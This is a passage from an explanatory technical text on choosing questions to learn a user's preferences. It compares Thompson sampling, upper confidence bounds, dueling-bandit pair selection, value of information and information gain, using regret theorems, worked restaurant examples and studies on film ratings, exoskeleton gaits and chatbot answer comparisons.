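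Sampling a possible user's utility for every item takes little computation when the list of items is finite. Over a continuous space, a sample from a Gaussian process is an entire function, which the system can only approximate.

### What the regret guarantees promise

Both rules come with theorems about cumulative regret, the utility lost over all the items asked about. Srinivas and colleagues proved the main one for UCB. With a finite list of items, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T questions satisfies

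R(T) ≤ √(C × T × β × γ) for every T.

C depends only on the noise. γ is the largest amount of information that T answers could give about the utilities, and it is smaller when items resemble one another. For a linear model with d features, γ grows like d × log T, because further answers add little once the system has estimated the user's weights well. As long as γ grows slowly, the average regret per question shrinks towards zero. Bandit researchers call such a method "no-regret", even though it can still lose utility along the way.

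The theorem also sets the parameter: β = 2 ln(N t² π² / 6δ) for N items at question t. With 100 items and δ = 0.1, the multiple of the standard deviation is 3.8 at the first question and 4.9 at the tenth. At the first question, an item with an expected utility of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25 scores 1.26, ahead of an item with an expected utility of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 1.08. This setting is so cautious that in a short conversation the rule would behave almost like maximum variance. Practitioners usually choose a smaller multiple, which gives up the guarantee.

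For 100 unrelated items with standard normal utilities, a noise variance of 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on UCB's regret over ten questions is about 98. Asking at random would lose about 25, because the best of 100 such items is on average 2.5 above the mean. The bound falls below the loss from random choice only after nearly 30,000 questions. That number would be lower if the items were similar, but the theorem is not evidence either way about how well UCB performs over ten questions.

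Thompson sampling has a bound on its expected regret of the same order as UCB's. Until recently, Thompson sampling's high-probability bound was much weaker because it grew in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, improved this to 1/√δ. At δ = 0.01, the factor falls from 100 to 10. The corresponding UCB bound grows with log(1/δ), which is 4.6 at the same δ.

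Takeno and Iwazaki also proved that Thompson sampling can't match UCB here in general, using an example with two items whose utilities have a correlation of one half. Suppose the true utilities are 8 and 9, both far above the prior mean, and the system asks about the first item several times. Its estimate for the first item is then about 8, which implies an estimate of about 4 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Thompson sampling would need a draw more than four standard deviations above that estimate to favor the second item, so it keeps asking about the worse one. UCB eventually switches because the multiple of the standard deviation it adds to each estimate grows with the number of questions. The example matters more in theory than in practice. The proof guarantees only a failure probability of at least a constant divided by T^17, and Takeno and Iwazaki note that Thompson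 sampling often does very well in use.

Another of their results is closer to what a recommender needs, because it counts only the questions about items that fall short of the best by more than a chosen tolerance. Under Thompson sampling, the expected number of such questions grows roughly like a power of log T for the common smooth kernels, far more slowly than the total number of questions.

All these theorems assume that the user's utilities are drawn from the prior, with the right kernel and independent Gaussian noise. The results for Thompson sampling also assume exact draws from the posterior. The guarantees don't cover a diner whose tastes don't fit the features or who changes their mind halfway. The theorems also bound cumulative regret, which may not be the right aim when only the final recommendation counts. They do give some assurance about the best item asked about, because its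 regret can't be larger than the average over all the items asked about.

### Film ratings

Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2013), in *Interactive Collaborative Filtering*, studied a case where cumulative regret does matter. Their system recommends items one after another and refines its predictions with each response. Earlier systems often interviewed new users before recommending anything. Zhao and colleagues wanted a single procedure that did both and aimed to maximize the user's total satisfaction.

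Their model learns a vector for each user and each item from past ratings and predicts a rating from the product of the two. For Thompson sampling, the system draws the vectors from their posteriors and recommends the item with the highest product. For UCB, it treats the item vectors as known and adds a bonus of c × √(log t) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation due to uncertainty about the user and c is a constant that needs tuning. They compared both rules with greedy and random choice, a popularity list, active learning and an interview.

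Zou, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Interactive Collaborative Filtering*, ran both rules again on three collections of film ratings, as baselines for a method of their own. They held back 10% of the users, treated them as new, and let each method recommend 40 films one at a time, using the user's recorded ratings as the responses. A rating of four or more counted as a success. The average number of successes per user was:

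| Method | MovieLens | EachMovie | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Most popular films | 15.6 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| Greedy, with learned vectors | 16.1 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| Greedy, with occasional random choices | 17.1 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 18.4 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| UCB | 19.1 | 23.9 | 17.9 |
| MeLU | 19.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 21.6 | 25.1 | 18.6 |

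Both rules beat the greedy methods on all three collections, and UCB was slightly ahead of Thompson sampling each time. The fairest comparison is with the greedy rule that sometimes picks at random, because it uses the same kind of model as they do. Over 40 recommendations, Thompson sampling had 1.2, 3.7 and 1.2 more successful films than that rule. The gains were already visible after ten recommendations on MovieLens, where the plain greedy method had 5.0 successes, Thompson sampling 5.9 and UCB 6.2.

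Most of the improvement over random choice, though, comes from knowing which films are popular. The last two rows also suggest that the prior can matter as much as the rule. MeLU learns from earlier users a starting point that adapts quickly to a new user, and then recommends greedily. It beat UCB on MovieLens, roughly matched it on EachMovie and lost on Netflix. The method of Zou and colleagues learns the whole questioning policy from earlier users, so no one has to design an exploration rule, and it did best on all three datasets. They argue that UCB and Thompson sampling are too pessimistic because they are designed to have good worst-case bounds.

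Recorded ratings are an imperfect substitute for a live user's answers. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, but the experiment treats these ratings as unbiased responses to whatever the system recommends.

### The 2016 restaurant study

Christakopoulou and colleagues applied the rules to something much closer to a short interview. Their system asked new users about restaurants chosen from 289 in Cambridge, and its belief was a model of the same general kind, with a vector for each user and each restaurant. They compared seven rules for choosing the restaurant to ask about. Five were the greedy rule, random choice, maximum variance, UCB and Thompson sampling, and the other two picked the restaurant that people in general like most or least.

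The study tested both yes-or-no questions and comparisons. A comparison needs two restaurants, but a rule for single items picks only one. The system therefore picks the first restaurant with its usual rule, updates a temporary copy of its belief as if the user had said they disliked that restaurant, and applies the same rule again to pick the second.

The pretended rating keeps the two items in the pair from being too similar. In the two-feature example, before any answers, a pretended rating of −1 for the item (1, 0) lowers the expected utility of (0.8, 0.6) from 0 to −0.4 and leaves (0, 1) at 0, so a greedy system would pair (1, 0) with (0, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Another way to form a pair with Thompson sampling is to sample twice.

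Data on real preferences came from 28 participants, who each labelled ten restaurants. The researchers created 50 test users by resampling from these participants and scored the system's ranked recommendations by average precision.

Data from earlier users made the largest difference. Before any questions, average precision was 0.217 without this data and 0.584 with it. With the better comparison methods, two questions raised average precision from 0.584 to between 0.734 and 0.780. The lower figure corresponds to the 25% improvement over a system that asks nothing, as reported in the abstract. After 15 yes-or-no questions, average precision reached 0.975.

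The greedy rule did as well as Thompson sampling and UCB on yes-or-no questions but worse than both on comparisons. A plausible reason is that a yes-or-no question can correct a greedy system. If the diner says no to the current favourite, that restaurant's expected utility falls and the system moves on to another. In a comparison, the diner usually picks one of the two restaurants even when they like neither, so a greedy system can keep getting positive feedback on mediocre restaurants.

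The good prior may also explain why greedy did so well on yes-or-no questions. When the prior already captures roughly how restaurants relate to one another, asking about the current favourite also gives information about many others, so deliberate exploration adds less.

The absolute numbers need more caution because each participant labelled ten of the 289 restaurants and the model filled in the other 279 preferences. The test users therefore had the kind of tastes the system assumed, which real diners may not have. The average precision of 0.975 after 15 questions shows how quickly the system can identify the tastes of a user who fits the model. The benefit of earlier users' data is probably also larger than it would be with real diners, because the model that filled in the missing preferences had learned from those same earlier users. The comparison between the seven rules is less affected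 because they all faced the same test users, but it still shows only how they perform when the belief model is right.

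## Choosing two items for the user to compare

Christakopoulou and colleagues adapted single-item rules to comparison questions. They used a rule to choose the first item, updated the model as if the user had disliked that item, and then used the same rule to choose the second. Most later work treats choosing a pair as a separate problem, because the answer to a comparison depends on both items.

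### What a comparison gives and what it costs

People often find it easier to compare two items than to rate one. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain that people are bad at sensing absolute amounts. Ratings also need a steady scale. A diner who gives the first restaurant 9 out of 10 has little room to rate a better one higher, but can still say which of the two is better. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) cites studies of information retrieval and autonomous driving in which people's comparisons were more reliable than their numerical scores.

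In return, the system learns less from each answer, because a choice between two items gives at most one bit of information. The system also has many more questions to choose from, since 100 restaurants form 4,950 pairs, and most of these pairs make poor questions. For example, the three restaurants from the previous section have the beliefs Beta(9, 3) for A, Beta(2, 1) for B and Beta(2, 6) for C. A has a 58% chance of having a higher utility than B. The chance of having a higher utility than C is 99% for A and 92% for B, so any question that includes C would mostly confirm what the system already expects.

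Two items can also be too close in value, because a user who values them equally answers at random. But people can have a hard time comparing very different options, according to the conclusions of *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, a 2017 paper on comparing several options at once.

Bandit researchers call this the dueling bandit problem. In each round, the system picks two items and learns only which one the user chose, so regret has to cover both items. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines average regret as the gap between the best item's utility and the mean utility of the pair, and weak regret as the gap between the best item's utility and that of the better item in the pair. If the diner's best restaurant has a utility of 0.9 and the system offers restaurants with utilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the average regret is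 0.35 and the weak regret is 0.1.

Average regret is the more common measure. It reaches zero only when the system asks the user to compare the best item with itself. This suits a service that shows people two options, both of which should be good, but in an interview the question would reveal nothing about the user's preferences.

### Two independent draws

Thompson sampling extends to pairs almost unchanged, because the system can simply draw twice:

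1. The system draws one possible set of utilities from its belief and takes the best item in that draw.
2. It draws a second set, independently of the first, and takes the best item in that one.
3. It asks the user to choose between the two items.
4. It updates the belief with the answer and starts again.

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, call this rule double Thompson sampling. As with single items, the system asks few questions about items that are very unlikely to be the best under its current belief. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* introduced self-sparring, which makes one draw for each place in the question. This is the same rule when there are two places, but it also lets the user compare three or more items at once.

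In the three-restaurant example, this rule would ask the diner to compare a restaurant with itself about half the time. A is the best in 57% of draws and B in 42%, so two independent draws both give A with probability 0.57², or 0.32, and both give B with probability 0.42², or 0.18. The answer to such a question is a coin flip whatever the true utilities are, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged.

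The system wastes more questions as it learns. At the start, with 100 restaurants and the same belief about each, two draws pick the same one only 1% of the time. Once the system believes one restaurant has a 90% chance of being the favourite and another has a 10% chance, the draws match 82% of the time. Pairing a very good item with itself adds little to average regret, but a system that can ask only ten questions needs to learn something from each one.

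Similar items cause a milder form of the same problem. In the previous section's example of 20 nearly identical pizzerias and one Ethiopian restaurant, a pizzeria came out best in 31% of draws. Two draws produce the Ethiopian restaurant both times in 48% of cases and a pizzeria both times in 10%, so only 43% of the questions compare the two kinds of food.

### Keeping the two items apart

The simplest fix is to repeat the second draw until it produces a different item. Top-two Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best option when only the final choice counts, works this way. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* adapts the idea to comparisons between whole sequences of behaviour and proves a bound on its simple regret. Redrawing can be slow when one item is almost certainly the best. If an item has a 99% chance of being the best and is drawn first, it takes 100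 more draws on average to get a different one.

Karlekar and colleagues avoid the repetition in their own system by making a single draw and pairing the items that rank highest in it. This never produces a duplicate, but it lets in weaker items, because the runner-up in a draw need not have much chance of being the favourite. In the example, C takes second place fairly often, whenever B happens to draw a low value:

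| Rule | A with B | Same restaurant twice | Any pair with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws | 49% | 51% | under 1% |
| Redraw until different | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Top two of one draw | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Another approach uses a draw to pick the first item, then chooses an opponent to suit it. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) takes this approach, although "double Thompson sampling" now often refers to two independent draws. The original method keeps a Beta belief about the probability that each item beats each other item. It draws a full table of these probabilities and picks the item with the most wins. It then redraws only the probabilities of beating that item and picks the opponent with the highest one. The method also uses confidence bounds to drop items that are unlikely to win, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*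 (2018) explains. The dueling Thompson sampling of González and colleagues (2017) also picks its first item from a draw, but its opponent is the item whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain.

None of these repairs deals fully with near-duplicates. If the system redraws until the items differ, it still pairs one pizzeria with another about 9% of the time. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both items together, which solves this. Their rule takes the pair with the highest value of

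estimated utility of x + estimated utility of x′ + uncertainty about the gap between x and x′.

The uncertainty is zero if x and x′ are the same item and close to zero if they are near-duplicates. If we use the standard deviation of the gap in place of their measure, the pair A and A scores 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50, A and B score 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.26 = 1.68, and A and C score 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 1.19, so the system asks about A and B. If the uncertainty had less than about a third of this weight, the system would ask about A and A, so this rule also needs a well-chosen weight.

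### Upper confidence bounds on who would win

UCB has no randomness, so running it twice on the same belief gives the same item twice. The opponent has to come from a different calculation. Relative UCB, which Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014, works directly with the probability that one item beats another:

1. For each pair, the system takes the share of past comparisons that the first item won and adds a bonus, √(α ln t / n). Here n is how often the user has compared these two items, t is the total number of comparisons, and α is a constant slightly above one half. The sum is an upper bound on the probability that the first item beats the second.
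2. The system lists the items whose upper bound is at least one half against every other item. These are the items that could still be the best. It picks one of them, at random if there are several.
3. As the opponent, it picks the item with the highest upper bound on beating the one it has just picked.

An item's probability of beating itself is exactly one half, so the system pairs an item with itself only when no other item could plausibly beat it more than half the time.

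Suppose a diner has answered ten questions, five of which compared A with B, and chose A in three of those five. With α = 0.51 the bonus is 0.48, so the upper bound is 1.08 for A over B and 0.88 for B over A, and both restaurants are still in contention. Because the method doesn't assume that utilities exist, it can handle people with circular tastes, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it can't use an answer to learn about similar items. With 100 restaurants, ten questions leave at least 4,940 pairs that the diner has never compared. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, arguing that this family of methods, including the original double Thompson sampling, works well only when the list of options is fairly short.

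Xu and colleagues bring the optimistic approach to utilities that similar items share. The opponent in their method is the item that the system introduced in the previous question:

1. The system collects all the utility functions that explain the past answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one does.
2. For each item, it finds the largest lead over the previous item that any of these functions allows.
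3. It asks the user to compare the previous item with the item that has the largest possible lead.

The previous item's lead over itself is always zero, so the system repeats it only when no other item could plausibly be better. The user also has to try only one new item per question, which matters when trying an item takes time, as when a room has to heat up before the user can judge it.

A weakness is that the method keeps the newest item, whether or not it won. If the newest restaurant is A, the largest plausible lead belongs to B, and the system asks the useful question. If the newest is C, the system spends another question on C. (Both results take the expected gap plus two standard deviations as the largest plausible lead.)

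Xu and colleagues tested their method on seven standard artificial functions with simulated answers. After 30 questions it had the lowest average loss on six of them, ahead of qEUBO (a value-of-information method), dueling Thompson sampling, and a method based on skew Gaussian processes. On another set of 30 functions, its cumulative regret was the lowest of the four, and qEUBO's was more than 2.5 times as high. Their method also needed less than a tenth of the computing time of dueling Thompson sampling.

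*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* points out a problem with this evidence. The method of Xu and colleagues sets some of its parameters using direct evaluations of the utility function, which a system that can only ask for comparisons can't get. The paper also reports that qEUBO and its predecessor outperform the Thompson sampling approaches. In the seven-function test, qEUBO did clearly better than dueling Thompson sampling on four functions and about the same or worse on three.

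Lazzaro and colleagues give a reason to prefer Thompson sampling anyway. Under UCB, the best item to ask about depends on its opponent, the item the system compares it with. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the belief about the user's tastes has a mean of (0.5, 0) and variances of 0.5 and 1, and the items are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). At one standard deviation, the item with the highest upper bound on its lead is (0, 1) if the opponent is (1, 0), and (1, 0) if the opponent is (0, 1). The designer's choice of opponent therefore influences the whole search. A Thompson draw gives each item one utility, so the same item is furthest ahead whatever the opponent. For example, the draw w = (0.2, 0.9) always selects (0, 1). This lets the system choose each item in the pair separately instead of searching through all the pairs.

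### Do comparisons need more questions than ratings?

Since 2024, several theorems have compared the two kinds of question. They share the basic assumptions that the user's utilities are a fixed function of limited size, smooth according to a kernel the system knows, and that the user's answers follow the logistic form. The prior plays no role, whereas the bounds in the previous section assumed that the utilities came from it. As before, T is the number of questions and γ is the most information that T answers could give.

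| Method | Growth of cumulative regret, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Ratings, ordinary UCB or Thompson sampling | γ√T |
| Ratings, best known methods | √(γT) |
| Comparisons, Xu and colleagues (2024) | (γT)^¾ |
| Comparisons, Kayal and colleagues (2025) | √(γT) |
| Comparisons, Lazzaro and colleagues (2026) | γ√T |
| Comparisons, Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2026) | γ√T |

Xu and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind on the regret of both items in a comparison. For smooth kernels, it is worse than the bound for ratings by a factor of about T^¼ after T questions, which is 10 when T is 10,000. They considered this reasonable because two ratings determine a comparison, but not the reverse.

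Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, showed that the gap isn't inherent. Much of the difficulty comes from lopsided comparisons. If utilities range from −5 to 5 and the user compares the best item with the worst, the answer is almost certain and reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. The theorems measure this with κ, the inverse slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap, which is over 22,000 in this case. For two equally good items the inverse slope is 4. Some earlier bounds grew with κ. Kayal and colleagues remove it from the main part of theirs by dividing the questions into rounds:

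1. Within a round, the system always asks about the pair whose gap is most uncertain.
2. At the end of the round, it discards every item that is unlikely to be the best, based on that round's answers.
3. The next round covers only the remaining items, so the comparisons become closer and closer.

Their bound also contains a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of items. The bound implies that, to recommend an item within a given distance of the best one, the system needs a number of comparisons of the same order as the number of ratings it would need.

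The difference between √(γT) and γ√T matters most when items have many features. Kayal and colleagues tested their method on 275 Yelp restaurants, each described by 32 numbers that a language model had derived from its reviews. With 32 features and a Matérn kernel, a common choice that assumes only moderate smoothness, γ grows like T^0.86. Then γ√T grows faster than T, so that bound is uninformative, while √(γT) grows like T^0.93, barely better than a constant loss on every question. The test used a smoother kernel and took 20 users' ratings as utilities. In it, the method had lower regret than MaxMinLCB, which chooses pairs through a two-player game.

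The method suits long runs. With ten questions, its schedule would put four in the first round and six in the second, and the system would ignore the first four answers when estimating utilities in the second round.

Lazzaro and colleagues analysed plain double Thompson sampling with two independent draws and proved a bound that matches the one for ordinary Thompson sampling with ratings. The theorem requires the system to draw from a distribution much wider than its belief, by a factor that grows over time. It also allows the system to compare an item with itself, so it doesn't show that the flaw is harmless in short conversations.

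The September 2026 result of Ben Yahmed and colleagues is not limited to kernels and covers any class of bounded utility functions, such as neural networks. They measure the complexity of a class by the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. κ does not appear in the main term of their bound, because a good system ends up comparing excellent items with each other, where the logistic curve is steepest. For linear utilities with d features, the main term grows like d√T, the best possible rate. They conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from ratings.

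The bound has a second term, which contains κ and does not shrink in a short conversation. With three features and utilities between −1 and 1, κ is about 9.5 and this term, κd³, is about 257 before any hidden constants. The total loss over ten questions can't exceed 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an interview that short.

Even where the rates are equal, experiments show a difference in the constants. Lazzaro and colleagues simulated a search among 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, using measured hydrogen yields as the utilities. Over 800 questions, Thompson sampling lost much less with ratings than any method did with comparisons. They then counted each rating as one, three, five or seven comparisons, and comparisons did better when a rating counted for enough of them. The theorems and the experiment both support choosing comparisons when they are easier or more reliable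 for the user, and expecting to need more of them.

### Fitting an exoskeleton to its wearer

Simulated users answer by formula, so even small trials with people are valuable. Tucker and colleagues used comparisons to adjust Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton, which is a motorised frame that can restore walking to people with impaired legs. Atalante has 12 powered joints and walks with gaits from a library that engineers compute in advance. No known formula predicts which gait a wearer will find comfortable.

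Their algorithm, CoSpar, builds on self-sparring and keeps a Gaussian process belief about the wearer's utility for each gait. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The system draws one set of utilities from the belief and selects the gait that is best in that draw.
2. The wearer walks with this gait.
3. The system asks whether they liked it more or less than the previous one. They can also say that they have no preference.
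4. The wearer can suggest a change, such as a longer step. The system records the suggested gait as preferred to the one they just tried, and can give this less weight than a direct comparison.

The system chooses each gait by a Thompson draw and asks the wearer to compare it with the gait from the previous trial. This gives 149 comparisons in 150 trials, nearly twice the 75 that separate pairs would give. In simulations on 100 random functions with 150 trials each, learning was slowest with separate pairs. Suggestions from the simulated wearer helped in every setting.

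CoSpar tuned step length for three people in an experiment. Each person walked for 20 trials, which gives at most 19 comparisons between consecutive gaits, plus any suggestions the person made. CoSpar settled on similar but distinct step lengths for the three, and tried more gaits in the regions that each person seemed to like. Each person then ranked three gaits blind as a check. Tucker and colleagues report that CoSpar consistently found the settings that users preferred. All three people used CoSpar, so the experiment can't show whether another rule would have needed fewer trials, and three people are too few to estimate how often CoSpar fails.

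A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), handled six settings at once, including step width, step duration and pelvis tilt. With ten values for each setting there are a million possible gaits, too many for a Gaussian process to update between trials. The system therefore picks a random line through the gait that currently looks best, and makes a Thompson draw only for gaits on that line and gaits it already has answers about. In simulations with six settings, it reached good gaits in about 20 trials if the simulated wearer also made suggestions.

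Six able-bodied people used this version. Most of their preferred gaits fitted a measure of dynamic stability, meaning balance that depends on continued movement. One person's preferences fitted measures of static stability instead, so a single default gait would probably have suited that person badly.

### Choosing pairs of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers also rely on comparisons. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt and use the rater's choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people like an answer. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind selected the two answers by double Thompson sampling, using a neural network that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. In tests with simulated raters, this method did best among the rules they tried and needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given quality than a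 system that didn't select its pairs.

*Duel-Evolve* improves a language model's answer to a single problem by having the same model compare candidate answers. It keeps a pool of candidates and a Gaussian belief about the quality of each, and uses Thompson sampling to decide which to compare. It drops any candidate whose highest plausible quality is below the leader's lowest, then prompts the model to write new answers based on the strongest ones. On MathBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, it reached 94% accuracy, 20 percentage points above the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it reached 37%, more than 12 points above similar iterative methods.

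These gains come from the whole system, including the new answers the model writes, so they don't measure what Thompson sampling adds. The comparisons here also stand in for a correct answer that exists but is hidden from the system. There is no independent correct answer for a diner's favourite restaurant, and a language model that judges on the diner's behalf can only guess at their taste.

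## Earlier Bayesian methods: value of information and information gain

Older Bayesian methods score each question by how much its answers would improve the system's recommendation. They predict each answer the user might give, work out what the system would recommend after that answer, and prefer the question with the largest improvement. This takes far more computing than Thompson sampling or the upper confidence bound, which look for items that might be the user's favourite and ask about those. Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation.

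### What an answer is worth

The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question q is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × max E[u(x) | r] − max E[u(x)].

The sum runs over the possible answers r, P(r) is the probability of each answer under the current belief, and each maximum runs over all the items x. The sum is the average expected utility of the item the system would recommend after the answer, and the last term is the expected utility of the item it would recommend now. EVOI can't be negative, because the system can always keep its current recommendation. EVOI is zero if no answer would change that recommendation.

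Chajewska and colleagues applied this measure to preference elicitation in 2000, using a medical decision. A pregnant woman can choose between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or have neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raises it more. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but the usual advice was to test every woman over 35. A full interview about her preferences was impractical because the problem has more than 70 possible outcomes.

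Their system starts from a prior that it can learn from the recorded utilities of earlier patients. It averages the utilities under its belief, finds the best strategy for those averages, and estimates how much utility the woman can expect to lose by following it. If the loss is below a threshold, the system stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest EVOI and repeats the process.

Each question offers her a choice between a particular outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Her answer places her utility for that outcome above or below p. There are infinitely many possible values of p, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a few need checking if the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The expected utility of each strategy is then a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome, and the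 most valuable p always lies where two of these lines cross. Traditional interviews vary p for a single outcome until the person is indifferent, whereas this system can move to another outcome as soon as a question about it is worth more.

### When no single question is worth asking

The formula is a one-step measure, because it values a question as if the conversation ended after the answer.

One-step EVOI can fail even on a tiny problem. Suppose the beliefs about three restaurants are Beta(9, 3) for A, Beta(2, 1) for B and Beta(2, 6) for C. A has the highest expected utility, 0.75. If the user says no to A, its expected utility falls to 0.69, which is still above B's 0.67. A yes to B would raise B to 0.75, tying it with A, and a yes to C would raise C only to 0.33. No single answer improves the recommendation, so the one-step EVOI of every yes-or-no question is zero.

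Two questions about B do have value. The diner says yes to both with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. Two yeses raise the estimate for B to 0.80, and the system then gains 0.05 by recommending B. The expected gain is 0.025, the most any plan with two yes-or-no questions can achieve. Neither rule looks ahead, but Thompson sampling often selects a question about B, and the upper confidence bound at the 95th percentile always does. The table gives the average gain from two questions under each rule.

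| Rule | Expected gain in utility |
|---|---|
| UCB, 95th percentile | 0.025 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.011 |
| Random choice | 0.005 |
| Greedy | 0.002 |
| One-step EVOI, stopping when no question has value | 0 |

This example doesn't show that Thompson sampling and UCB are better than EVOI in general. EVOI would find the best plan if it looked two questions ahead. Even one-step EVOI would choose B if A had one fewer yes, which would lower A's expected utility to 0.73. Thompson sampling and UCB ignore how many questions remain, so they would still favour B if the system had only one question left and the answer could not help. The gain of 0.025 also depends on the second yes being new evidence, so in practice the system would need two different questions that both give information about B.

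Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* gives a sharper example of one-step EVOI stopping too early. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user values two neighbouring ones at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0 to 0.1. The system doesn't know which two the user likes. It can choose one of six gambles, each an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, or a safe option worth 0.7 to 0.8. If it learns that the user likes outcome 1, the favourite pair is either 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. Each of the two matching gambles then has an expected utility of 0.725, still below the safe option's 0.75. A second question identifies the pair and raises the expected utility to 0.95. One-step EVOI never asks the first question and recommends the safe option immediately.

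Boutilier's solution treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, at some cost, or make a recommendation and end the conversation. The value of a belief is the larger of two numbers:

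- the expected utility of the best recommendation under that belief
- the discounted average value of the beliefs that the best question could lead to, minus the cost of asking it

Because the definition refers to itself, the computer finds the values by starting from a rough estimate and updating it many times. It does this before any user session, and can then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. In 2002, these updates took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions. For 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the reported 240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each come to about 38 hours. The approximation was also so inaccurate that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

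### Information gain

Information gain ignores the recommendation and measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and an event with a certain outcome has none. The information gain of a question q is

IG(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | utilities)].

The first term is the entropy of the answer under the current belief. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the user's utilities were known exactly, so it measures the user's own inconsistency. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict under the current belief but would be easy to predict given the user's utilities.

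Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which data to collect, often uses information gain. This criterion suits problems where the goal is to estimate every item's utility accurately. With numerical ratings and Gaussian noise, the information gain is ½ log₂(1 + v/s), where v is the variance of the item's utility and s is the variance of the noise. It is therefore highest for the item whose utility is most uncertain, so the rule makes the same choices as maximum variance.

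The three restaurants show how the two criteria differ. In the comparison questions below, the diner always names the restaurant they truly value more.

| Question | EVOI | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Would you like A? | 0 | 0.06 |
| Would you like B? | 0 | 0.20 |
| Would you like C? | 0 | 0.08 |
| A or B? | 0.068 | 0.98 |
| A or C? | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| B or C? | 0 | 0.41 |

"A or B?" scores highest under both criteria. Unlike one-step EVOI, information gain also helps in choosing a yes-or-no question, and it ranks B as the best item to ask about. But it ranks C above A, although C would need 17 yeses in a row to overtake A. It also scores "B or C?" nearly six times as high as "A or C?", although the system would recommend A whatever the diner answered to "B or C?"

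In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues also object that often only a small part of the information matters for the decision, but note that information gain is often easier to compute. They cite Canal and colleagues (2019), who choose the pair whose answer reveals most about the user's position in a space of tastes, and Rokach and colleagues (2012), who choose the pair that leaves the narrowest posterior.

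The comparison questions have higher EVOI than the yes-or-no questions partly because comparisons are assumed to be error-free. Under the Beta model, a diner whose utility for B is 0.7 says no to B 30% of the time, so a single yes or no is much weaker evidence than an error-free comparison.

### Expected improvement for comparisons

In 2007, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh adapted expected improvement, a standard rule in Bayesian optimization, to comparison questions. The expected improvement of an item x is E[max(0, u(x) − m)], where m is the expected utility of the best item so far. This is the average amount by which x's utility exceeds m, counted as zero when it falls short. In the version Brochu and colleagues used for animation design in 2010, the user compares the item with the highest expected utility among those already seen with the item that has the highest expected improvement over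 it.

With A as the first item, the expected improvement is 0.057 for B and 0.00005 for C, so the system asks the user to compare A with B. B's expected improvement is lower than the EVOI of 0.068 because the formula treats A's utility as known to be 0.75, although A could turn out worse.

Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, used the same quantity to approximate EVOI itself. They began with five requirements for a practical system:

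- It proposes each question within a few seconds.
- It learns about attributes, so that one answer informs it about many items.
- It asks questions that are easy to answer, for which they chose comparisons.
- It tolerates inconsistent answers.
- It evaluates no more questions per turn than there are items.

Their belief about the utility of each attribute value, such as a particular computer manufacturer, is an independent Gaussian, and an item's utility is the sum of the utilities of its attribute values. They update this belief with a method based on TrueSkill, a system for rating the skill of players in teams, by treating each item as a team and its attribute values as the players.

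To score a question, the system calculates the expected improvement of every other item over the current best item and takes the largest as its estimate of the loss from stopping now. It then calculates what its belief and the loss would be after each of the three possible answers (the first item, the second or no preference). The score is the average fall in the loss.

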